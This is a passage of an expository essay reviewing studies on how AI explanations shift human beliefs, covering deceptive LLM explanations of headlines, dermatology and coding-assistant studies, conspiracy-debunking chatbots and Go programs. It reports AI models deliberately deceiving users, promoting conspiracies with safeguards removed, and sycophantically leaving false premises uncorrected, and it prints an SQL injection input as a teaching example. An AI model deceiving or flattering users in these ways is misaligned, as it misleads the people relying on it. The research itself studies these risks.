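An explanation could make an AI's verdict easier to check, but it could also make a wrong verdict more convincing. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 589 people who each judged 20 news headlines. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. About half of the participants were also given reasons for the verdict. Roughly half of the AI's responses were deceptive, meaning they called a true headline false or a false one true.

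An earlier preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports that a deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and that adding deceptive reasons raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the reasons lowered it by a further 0.72. The explanations therefore made the deception considerably stronger, even though they came from GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT.

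The deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The researchers suggest that false claims may be more novel or emotional, but a simpler possibility is that people who already believe a true headline have little room to raise their ratings after an honest explanation. The comparison therefore doesn't show that falsehoods are naturally more persuasive.

People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid, but validity made no significant difference for true headlines. An explanation is logically valid if its verdict must be true whenever its stated reasons are true. An invalid one might argue that a television network plans to expand because it has supported a certain politician, although a network with no such plans could also have supported that politician.

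This defence would fail against many subtle flaws, because the reasoning in a flawed explanation can be valid. In the equal-transit argument, the air above the wing must move faster because it has farther to go and has to reach the back edge at the same time as the air below. This reasoning is valid, but one of the premises is false, and a reader can find that error only by knowing some physics or looking up an experiment. Logic is more useful against the *p*-value gloss, which reverses a conditional probability, but most psychology textbooks contain that mistake.

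People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline that came with a deceptive explanation. However, self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of actual knowledge, and recognising a false news story is a different task from spotting a flaw in an explanation of how something works.

### The same explanation for laypeople and doctors

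Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, the preprint of a study that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared written explanations with other kinds of AI help. They tested 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. The laypeople looked at 12 photographs and judged whether each showed a melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Participants saw its verdict in one of four forms, and their accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

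| What the AI provided | Change when it was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Verdict and heat map of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Verdict and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Verdict and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations therefore helped laypeople most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. They produced the largest overall gain because the AI was usually right. On these figures, laypeople would do better with written explanations than with bare verdicts unless the AI was wrong more than about 42% of the time.

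Drift depends on both how many errors people make and whether they make the same ones. Adding a written explanation to the AI's verdict increased the damage from each wrong answer by almost half. An explanation can therefore reduce the total number of mistakes while causing more readers to share those that remain, and someone who tracked only average accuracy would see just the improvement.

The flaws in these explanations were mostly subtle. The explanations rarely invented features that weren't in the image, but they often described ambiguous features as signs of melanoma. In one case, the AI called a harmless mole a melanoma, and the explanation added that its two halves didn't match. A layperson can find some truth in that for almost any mole. The explanations came from GPT-4V, an older model, and Xu and colleagues note that their instructions to it may have encouraged a confident tone.

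The physicians had a harder task because they had to name the disease. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, whichever kind of help they had. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news item from lead author Orson Xu's department, describes expertise as "a firewall". Without help, however, the physicians named the right disease for only 11.5% of images, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy by much. The result doesn't show whether they resisted wrong diagnoses or would have been wrong anyway.

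A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task provides somewhat better evidence. Students were more likely than physicians to get every answer wrong where the AI was wrong, by about 7 points after adjustment. Less skilled people could also make these errors without following the AI, so the comparison doesn't fully solve the problem. The share of physicians who failed this way was 19 points higher when they saw the AI's written explanation before making their own diagnosis than when they saw it afterward.

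### Reasons that raise compliance

The dermatology study had correct answers to measure against, but many professional judgements don't. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, had 228 evaluators make 3,002 screening decisions on 48 innovations. Some worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The rationale made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendation but didn't improve their decisions.

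*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that a revised version of the paper goes further, finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. Evaluators who read the reasons were less likely to overrule a wrong recommendation, and they rejected more proposals that an expert panel thought should advance. The researchers attribute this to the rationales "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The panel's view is only an opinion about which ideas are promising, so some of the rejections it disagreed with may have been reasonable.

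*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), an earlier abstract from the project, reports that on subjective criteria, both expert and non-expert screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. But when the AI judged that a proposal failed an objective criterion, screeners whose mouse movements suggested deeper engagement with its recommendation overruled it more often, especially if it gave reasons. Reasons may therefore help people who examine them, at least where there is a fact to check, but mislead those who only read them.

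### What reduces the bias

Critics of the fourth premise can reply that people check well under the right conditions, such as when checking is easy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes research by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues on whether explanations reduce overreliance when they take less effort to examine. The title of their paper, *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, gives their answer. An explanation such as a route drawn through a maze is easy to check because anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall, but a reader would need a wind tunnel or a trustworthy source to check a causal account of lift.

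Accountability can also reduce automation bias. In a follow-up experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less of it among people who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Beck and colleagues found no benefit from a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants, but the bonus was only 75 pence. Both results fit if accountability makes people check more carefully without giving them knowledge they lack. It also does little for someone who asks a chatbot a question in private, because nobody will review what that person came to believe.

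People can also commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The dermatology results support this practice, at least for physicians, and Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that slow, deliberate thinking reduces the influence of the first suggestion. A diagnostician can easily work in this order, but a learner who asks why a wing produces lift often has no answer to commit to. Even a guess, though, might make a conflict with the AI's answer easier to notice.

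Expertise is the best-supported defence. More experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a non-expert uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion. The fourth premise is therefore weakest for flaws in an expert's own field that the expert gets to see.

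### When the next experts learn from the same AI

That protection depends on where the expert's knowledge came from. Today's experienced radiologists trained before chatbots, so their knowledge is largely independent of the AI's output. The carry-over experiments suggest that some trainees who learn the same subject from an AI explainer would absorb its systematic errors. When the AI later repeats one of those errors, it will seem correct to them because it matches what they learned.

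Suppose five colleagues review a document that contains a conceptual error, and each has an independent 31% chance of catching it. The probability that at least one of them catches it is $1 - 0.69^5$, or about 84%. If three of them had learned the same error as students, only the other two could catch it, and the probability would fall to $1 - 0.69^2$, or about 52%, even though the number of reviewers and their qualifications had not changed. This has already happened in psychology, where many lecturers who could have corrected textbook errors about *p*-values misunderstood *p*-values themselves.

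Trainees also have good reason to rely on AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and helped much less when the lists were biased. The less experienced physicians, who gain most from the AI, will later have to check it. Even knowledge gained without AI may weaken if it isn't used. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. This is a loss of skill rather than a misconception, but a less skilled clinician will also catch fewer of the AI's errors.

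No study appears to have followed trainees who learned mainly from AI into their working lives. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a review, traces the warnings about such trainees largely to opinion pieces and surveys. Learning from AI may cause less trouble than these warnings suggest, because trainees still learn from supervisors and textbooks. Developers also keep replacing their models, so a new model's explanations may contradict an old one's unless both contain the same error. Some professions also get feedback that no explanation can influence. For example, a dermatologist who misjudges a mole may discover the mistake from a biopsy.

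## What security studies of code assistants show

If AI is causing drift anywhere, it is likely to show in programming, because programmers adopted AI earlier than most professions and other people can find and count the security mistakes in their code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used coding agents every day at work. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a program's files, edits them and runs tests, instead of only suggesting text.

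Researchers have studied the security of AI-written code since 2021. Their results bear on three claims: that AI writes insecure code, that users put this code into their programs, and that they come to hold false beliefs about security. Only the false beliefs would count as drift, but most of the research is about the code.

### An example: SQL injection

Many programs keep their data in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. These two lines of Python look up a student by a name that someone has typed into a form:

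```python
query = "SELECT * FROM students WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

If someone types `Ana`, the command ends in `name = 'Ana'` and the database returns Ana's record. But someone could type `x' OR '1'='1`. The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, so the command ends in `name = 'x' OR '1'='1'`. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every student's record. This attack is called SQL injection, and variants of it can change or delete data.

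The safe form sends the command and the name separately:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM students WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The database determines the command's meaning from the first part alone, so it treats whatever the user typed only as a name.

Suppose a programmer asks an AI explainer about the first version, and it says the code is safe because the quotation marks around the name make the database treat anything inside them as text. This explanation is subtly flawed because it omits the condition that the name itself must not contain a quotation mark. It gives the right result for nearly every name, and a programmer who believed it would write the same vulnerability into one program after another.

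Someone who believes the false account will also expect a search for O'Brien to work, but the apostrophe ends the name early and the database reports an error. A researcher could therefore test for the misconception by asking programmers what that search would do. The insecure code alone isn't evidence of the misconception, because a programmer who pasted in the first version may have no view about quotation marks.

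### The early studies

GitHub Copilot, released as a preview in 2021, suggested code as a programmer typed. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave it 89 unfinished programs in which an obvious way of completing the code could introduce a known weakness, and requested up to 25 completions of each. They checked the 1,689 resulting programs by hand or with CodeQL, a program that scans code for flaws. About 40% contained the weakness being tested for. In one example, Copilot completed a website's login code with a query open to SQL injection.

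The 40% rate comes from situations that the researchers chose because they invite mistakes, and the study had no human programmers for comparison. The rate also fell as the product changed. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, a 2024 study of security practices, cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions dropped from 36.54% to 27.25%. According to Pearce and colleagues, the flaws arise because a model produces the code most likely to follow what is already there, and much of the public code it learned from is insecure.

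To find out what happens when people use such a tool, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for a set of short security-related tasks. Everyone could search the web, and 33 of them could also use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. The shares of fully secure answers on the five tasks that the researchers analysed were as follows:

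| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to an SQL table (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number (C) | 21% | 14% |

People with the AI did worse on four of the five tasks, but the group without it had only 14 members. Perry and colleagues' pooled regression, which adjusts for people's background, implies that the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the AI (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 1.02 times, *p* = .056). This is evidence of harm, but the size of the harm is very uncertain.

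The SQL result is weaker than it looks. Perry and colleagues report that 36% of people with the AI wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it (*p* = .041). But their detailed breakdown gives 21% for the group without AI, and that group's results add up to 100% only with this figure. If 21% is correct, three people in that group wrote vulnerable code instead of one, and the *p*-value would be about 0.3.

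On every task, people with the AI also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. This belief was false, but it was about their own code, not about how security works. One participant came closer to a lasting misconception. The assistant had supplied a sound encryption method that produces a tag, which the recipient needs to check that nobody has altered the message, but the code didn't return the tag. According to Perry and colleagues, the participant concluded that the tag wasn't necessary, a belief that would lead anyone who kept it to leave the tag out again.

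### Why another experiment found a smaller effect

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, randomly divided 58 students into two groups and gave them two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C. The group that received suggestions from a smaller Codex model averaged 2.21 severe flaws per function, about 6% more than the 2.09 in the group without AI. Per line of code, the group with AI had slightly fewer flaws.

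The researchers had set 10% as the largest increase they would tolerate, and their test on the functions that compiled supported the claim that the true increase per line was below this limit (*p* = .04). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* reports the limit as a finding that AI suggestions cause "only 10% more security bugs".

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes the conclusions of the two experiments as partly conflicting, but several differences in design, including the programming language, could account for the gap. Perry and colleagues also found no large difference in security on their C task. Participants in that task never copied the assistant's output directly, partly because it was often in another language, so any flaws in it were unlikely to reach their code. On the SQL task, people without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs, compared with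 7% for those with experience.

An assistant makes code less secure only if it makes errors at a higher rate than its user. Programs that Sandoval and colleagues generated entirely with the model had 2.02 severe flaws per function, about the same as the students' programs. In the group with AI, people wrote 60% of the code and introduced 63% of its flaws, so accepting a suggestion was about as risky as writing the line oneself. Similar error rates are likely in C, because programmers must manage memory by hand and nearly everyone makes mistakes. In the other tasks, people without the AI could often find a safe method on the web, and Perry and colleagues suspect that people with it were less likely to look.

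The students working in C also had more time and a set of ready-made tests. Both experiments were small enough that chance could explain part of the disagreement.

### Where things stand in 2025 and 2026

Recent laboratory tests still find high rates of insecure code. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave seven models 500 prompts each and found vulnerabilities in 48% to 62% of the results. None of the seven is a leading model of late 2026. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a finding by Wessling that 45% of AI code samples failed security tests and that newer and larger models did no better. Sun and colleagues, however, write that newer generations produce fewer vulnerabilities, though still some. In *Broken by Default*, GPT-4.1 produced vulnerable code less often than the older GPT-4o (54% against 62%), but Llama 4 Scout did so slightly more often than the older Llama 3.3 (61% against 58%).

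Vulnerability rates look much lower in real projects than in laboratory tests. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) scanned 7,703 public files that programmers had credited to AI tools, mostly ChatGPT, and found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9% of the code. Most code does nothing that an attacker could exploit, whereas laboratory prompts often ask for code that could have a security flaw. The sample includes only files whose programmers chose to credit an AI, and 39% of the files involved documentation, which may lower the rate.

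*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) examined more than 33,000 changes that AI agents had proposed to software projects. About 2% of them (675) related to security, and these introduced a small set of recurring weaknesses, including injection flaws. This is some evidence that the agents' errors are systematic, since random errors would be more varied.

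Sun and colleagues tested one way such errors could recur. They gave agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 96 tasks that required adding a new web application to a collection of existing ones. The existing applications were unrelated to the new one, but in one version of the collection they contained vulnerabilities. These vulnerable applications reduced the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with having no other applications.

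The effect was much larger in the second experiment, which used real projects in C and C++. Sun and colleagues removed code at the site of a known vulnerability and asked agents to fill the gap, while similar code elsewhere in the project was either more secure or less secure. The rate of secure code was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. This average comes from only 20 pairs of tasks, all at sites of past mistakes, so it doesn't apply to ordinary programming. Instructions to be careful about security weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

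The agents often had the knowledge to avoid these flaws. When Sun and colleagues asked them to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. When the researchers asked why they had written the code that way, the agents pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. A programmer might find that explanation reassuring, since matching existing code is usually good practice.

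An insecure pattern can therefore spread through a project even if no one believes anything false, because each copy can itself be copied. The project's files preserve the error, much as textbooks preserved the *p*-value gloss in psychology. Secure code spread in the same way, with agents writing more secure applications when the existing ones were secure than when there were none.

### Whether users put the flaws into their programs

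A high rate of insecure suggestions matters less if programmers reject them. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment by Oh and colleagues with 30 professionals. The participants were more likely to write insecure code when someone had tampered with their assistant to make it suggest such code. This result fits research on automation bias in other fields.

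Jost and colleagues tested an ordinary assistant in their own experiment. They hired developers, mostly freelancers, to build a small website with user accounts, and told everyone to pay attention to security. Some developers used no AI, some used the free version of Google's Gemini, and some used the paid version. The researchers scored the websites of 159 developers from 0 to 5 for avoiding flaws such as SQL injection. They found no significant difference between the three groups, but developers with more programming experience wrote safer code.

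The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a smaller one. The researchers also excluded 30 of the original 189 developers for not using their assigned tools, which may have made the groups less comparable. Still, this is the largest of the three experiments, and it suggests that by the mid-2020s an assistant no longer made much difference to security.

Programmers also copied insecure code before they had AI. Perry and colleagues cite a finding that 15.4% of Android apps contained snippets from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and that 97.9% of these had vulnerabilities. As with textbooks, the relevant comparison is between AI and the sources it replaces.

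### Whether users come to believe something false

Insecure code is weak evidence of what its author believes. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 15 professional engineers who used AI assistants for tasks where security mattered. None of them asked for secure code in their first prompts. Some had just described the relevant danger in an interview, so a count of flaws in their code would have wrongly suggested that they didn't know about it.

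Confidence is also a poor guide to whether code is secure. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports that no participant wrote a fully secure solution, with or without AI, yet most said they were confident their code was secure. On one task, three people without AI and one with it recognised that their solution was insecure. On the other, five without AI and two with it did. AI may have made people slightly less aware of their mistakes, but most people in both groups were unaware of them.

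Researchers have to test programmers without AI to find out whether it changes what they understand. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this for general programming in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, to complete two tasks with it. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

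The group that had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test (*p* = .01), a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations, and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves. If so, AI may weaken the skill that people need most to check its work.

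Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it conceptual questions, or asked it to explain the code it wrote, averaged 65% or more, while those who left the writing or debugging to it averaged less than 40%. Each group had only about a dozen people. They also chose their own approach, so the more capable or curious ones may have asked more questions.

These results concern gaps in people's knowledge rather than false beliefs. The assistant could produce correct code for both tasks, and the quiz didn't test whether people had picked up any particular error from it.

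The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people remembered later. No study described here gives programmers a false explanation of a security flaw, such as the one about quotation marks, and later tests them on it without AI. Such experiments are getting harder to run. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next about 25% did despite explicit warnings.

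### Why software is a favourable case for correction

Programmers have unusually good ways of finding mistakes. CodeQL automatically flagged the SQL injection in Copilot's login code. Other tools feed a program unexpected inputs until it crashes, and Sandoval and colleagues mention a Google service that does this continuously for more than 650 projects. Attackers look for the flaws these tools miss. When someone finds a flaw, a programmer can often fix it for every user with one update.

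Ordinary testing helps much less, because insecure code usually works. One participant in Perry and colleagues' study wrote tests for the AI's code and submitted it when it passed, but the tests checked only whether the code worked. The flawed SQL query would pass any test that used names like Ana. Sandoval and colleagues found that scanners raised too many false alarms and missed too many real flaws, so three of the researchers spent 22 hours reading the programs together.

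Individual programmers don't learn much from attacks either. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company VulnCheck that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities. A programmer who believes that quotation marks prevent SQL injection could therefore work for years without seeing an attack succeed. And if a scanner reports the flaw and an agent repairs it, the programmer may never learn why the first version was wrong.

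SQL injection has persisted even though introductory security courses cover it, scanners can detect it and the safe form is no harder to write. It was among the ten most dangerous software weaknesses in a 2021 ranking by the research organisation MITRE, and injection flaws were still turning up in code written by AI agents in 2026.

Fields without scanners or attackers to expose mistakes, such as psychology and teaching, should correct their errors more slowly than programming does. Little drift among programmers would therefore be weak evidence about those fields, but a lot of drift would be a bad sign for them. Medicine probably falls somewhere in between.

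### Why vulnerability counts mislead

Counting vulnerabilities is not a substitute for the experiments. Organisations around the world record newly found flaws in a shared public list. By mid-November 2026 the list had gained more than 100,000 entries for the year, more than twice the total for 2025, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*. AI now writes much of the world's code, but this increase does not by itself show that AI has made software twice as insecure.

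But VulnCheck credits most of the surge to researchers who use AI to *find* flaws. The number of recorded flaws is roughly

$$\text{flaws recorded} = \text{flaws present} \times \text{share found that year}$$

so it can rise while software improves. Suppose there were a million undiscovered flaws in 2025 and researchers found 5% of them, or 50,000. If the next year began with only 900,000 and researchers found 11%, the count would rise to 99,000. The same increase would also fit a world with 1.5 million flaws, of which researchers found 6.6%. The count alone can't distinguish between these cases. Many of the flaws found in 2026 were presumably also written years earlier, before AI wrote much code.

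The list grew partly because more organisations gained the right to add entries, according to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks vulnerabilities and attacks.

Counting only the flaws that attackers exploit avoids some of these problems. Cornelißen reports that the exploited share has stayed near 1.4%, but because the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled. Google's researchers, who use a narrower count, also found an increase, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, they attribute the rise mainly to attackers who quickly turn published flaws into working attacks, with AI probably helping some of them. The number of exploited flaws therefore depends on how active attackers are as well as on how secure the code is.

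Even a perfect count of the flaws in new code wouldn't measure misconceptions, because the same insecure line can come from a programmer who misunderstands quotation marks, a programmer in a hurry or an agent that copies a neighbouring file.

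## Evidence that AI explanations correct misconceptions

Human understanding could also drift towards the truth, since an AI explainer that is right more often than the sources it replaces would slowly make false beliefs rarer. Unlike a textbook, it can also ask what a person believes and respond to their reasons. The best evidence that this works comes from studies of conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought almost impossible to correct with facts.

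### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in a sentence, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Some then talked for about eight minutes with the model, which had been given their reasons and instructed to argue against the theory. The others talked to it about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

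In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group (1.15 standard deviations). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (0.79 standard deviations). Most people still leaned towards their theory, but less firmly. In the first experiment, 27% of the debunking group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. A professional fact-checker assessed 128 claims from a sample of the AI's messages and rated 127 true and one misleading.

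The effect had not measurably faded when the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again ten days and two months later. Two months is much longer than any of the carry-over experiments lasted. If a true explanation from a chatbot can change beliefs for that long, a convincing false one might too, although people may have come across support for the true explanations in the meantime.

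In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, covering 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. These data still show a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who was not involved in the paper, says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

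Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two new experiments to find out which parts of the conversation matter:

| What participants received | Model | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation as in 2024 | GPT-4 | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | GPT-4 | 11.6 |
| AI's answers about half as long | GPT-4 | 13.8 |
| Warning that the AI would try to persuade them | GPT-4 | 9.1 |
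| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | GPT-4 | 3.8 |
| Conversation as in 2024 | GPT-5.2 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message | GPT-5.2 | 11.8 |
| Conversation on an unrelated topic | GPT-5.2 | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect, although the first experiment could have missed differences of several points between the other versions. The single-message version is the most relevant here because it is closer to an ordinary explanation than a debate is. Trust in AI strengthened the effect only modestly. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the method also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human.

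Other replications used different models and beliefs. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, 1,802 Republicans who believed fraud had affected the 2020 election became less confident in that belief after an AI responded to their particular claims, compared with people who read only that the claims were wrong. This matches the warehouse experiments, in which a plain retraction did little.

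### Where the method is weaker

Long-standing conspiracy theories are an easy case for AI in one respect, because the models have learned from decades of written refutations. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations with AI within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk, when little was known. Belief fell by about 7 points more than in the control group, roughly half the earlier effect. The conversations also reduced belief by about 6 points more than a fact sheet with the available information.

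Later effects were mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had discussed it with the debunking AI were less likely to suspect a cover-up of the second attempt. But people who had discussed Kirk's assassination with the AI were no less suspicious about an attack on a church a few weeks later.

People who choose to talk to a debunking chatbot may also react differently from paid participants. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined data from visitors to a public website offering such a chatbot. Of those who finished, 61% became less certain of the theory they had described, 23% didn't change and 17% became more certain. The most common response, given by 9% of visitors, was 100% certainty both before and after. There was no control group, the visitors were mostly highly educated Democrats, and some were probably joking, so these figures are weak evidence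 of the average effect, but they do suggest that some firm believers will not change their minds.

A more serious problem is that the same method can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told GPT-4o to argue either for or against it. With the model's safeguards removed, its arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and its arguments against lowered belief by 12.1. The standard model produced similar results. The group given arguments for the theory also rated them as stronger and more informative than the other group rated the arguments against it.

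When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, debunking still lowered belief by 11 points, but promotion raised it by only 4.6. This supports the optimistic case, since commercial AI explainers are supposed to be accurate. Some of the 4.6-point rise came from statements that were true but left out context. These omissions are the kind of dropped condition described earlier, and a fact-checker who checked an answer sentence by sentence could miss them.

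A second conversation rebutted the false claims one by one and brought belief below its starting point. But the researchers knew who had been misled and arranged the correction immediately, which nobody does for a student who receives a subtly flawed explanation.

The experiments also give some evidence against the fifth premise, that misconceptions spread faster than people correct them. After a debunking conversation, the share of people who said they would publicly post something in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After a conversation with one of the three models that usually agreed to promote the theory, that share rose by only 4 to 9 points, even though private belief had shifted by 16 to 23. People seem careful about repeating claims that might embarrass them. A student pilot who repeats the equal-transit account of lift doesn't have that worry, because the account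 sounds like ordinary physics.

### Myths about learning

In the debunking experiments, the AI had instructions to challenge a specific belief. An ordinary user may ask a question that assumes a false belief without stating it.

Models do well when asked directly about misconceptions. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) tested models on 50 popular myths, such as the claim that handwriting reveals personality, and found that the models accepted far fewer than people do. *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior* (Richter, Spitzer and colleagues) found the same for neuromyths, which are false beliefs about the brain and learning. Educators are a weak standard of comparison, since Spanish teachers in *Neuromyths in Education* failed to recognise 49% of such myths, but they are among the people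 a trainee teacher would otherwise ask.

When Richter and colleagues put the myths inside practical questions, the models often didn't point out the false assumptions, even though they had rejected the myths when asked about them directly. If a teacher asks for exercises for the visual learners in a class, for example, a reply that only lists exercises treats "visual learner" as a real category, and the teacher comes away a little surer that it is one. In a press release from the German news service idw, Markus Spitzer questions whether schools want teaching aids whose answers are "only coincidentally correct".

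This failure takes less prompting than the one Kasneci and Kasneci measured, in which a student pressed the tutor to agree. The two may still have a similar cause, since a model meant to be helpful will tend to answer the question as asked. Capable models seem to have less trouble with open disagreement. In *Check My Work?* (2025), GPT-4.1 switched to an answer the user had suggested on 6% of questions, and weaker models tended to switch more often.

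Richter and colleagues found that models did better when users asked them to correct any unsupported assumptions. Moeller and Spitzer (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Catch Educational Neuromyths?*, recommend that teachers include this request in their prompts. However, a teacher who believes in learning styles has no particular reason to do so. Developers could give models this instruction by default, which would help people who don't know they need it.

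AI may reduce belief in a myth among people who wonder whether it is true, but not among people who take it for granted. When nine in ten teachers believe a myth, those who take it for granted probably far outnumber those who wonder about it.

### Go players and their programs

Players of the board game Go have learned from superhuman AI for about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and similar programs soon became standard training tools. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. A Go program estimated how much worse each move was than the program's own choice.

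Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these were better than earlier novel moves. The study has no control group, so other changes in training could explain part of the improvement. But the timing is consistent with AI being a cause, and the players chose these moves without help. If AI had mainly made professionals dependent on it, their unaided play would probably have gotten worse.

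Go programs also have systematic blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its most successful strategy was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surround it. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. A strong amateur learned the strategy and beat KataGo with it without a computer's help, and the attack sometimes worked on other programs.

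Professionals probably have not inherited this blind spot, because a human player can see that the ring is in danger by counting the empty points next to it. Such rings are also rare in ordinary games, so players would seldom have seen a program misjudge one. But no published study appears to have tested players on these positions.

A subtler blind spot would be harder to rule out. Suppose the programs slightly overvalue a certain opening, and professionals adopt it. Opponents normally punish a poor move, but those who trained with the same programs wouldn't recognize this one as a mistake. The study of professional moves wouldn't reveal it either, because a Go program judged the moves and would score the shared error as an improvement. The overall gain is probably real, since the programs are far stronger than any human, but this measure can't detect errors that players share with the programs,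 which are the ones that matter most for drift.

### Trials of AI tutors

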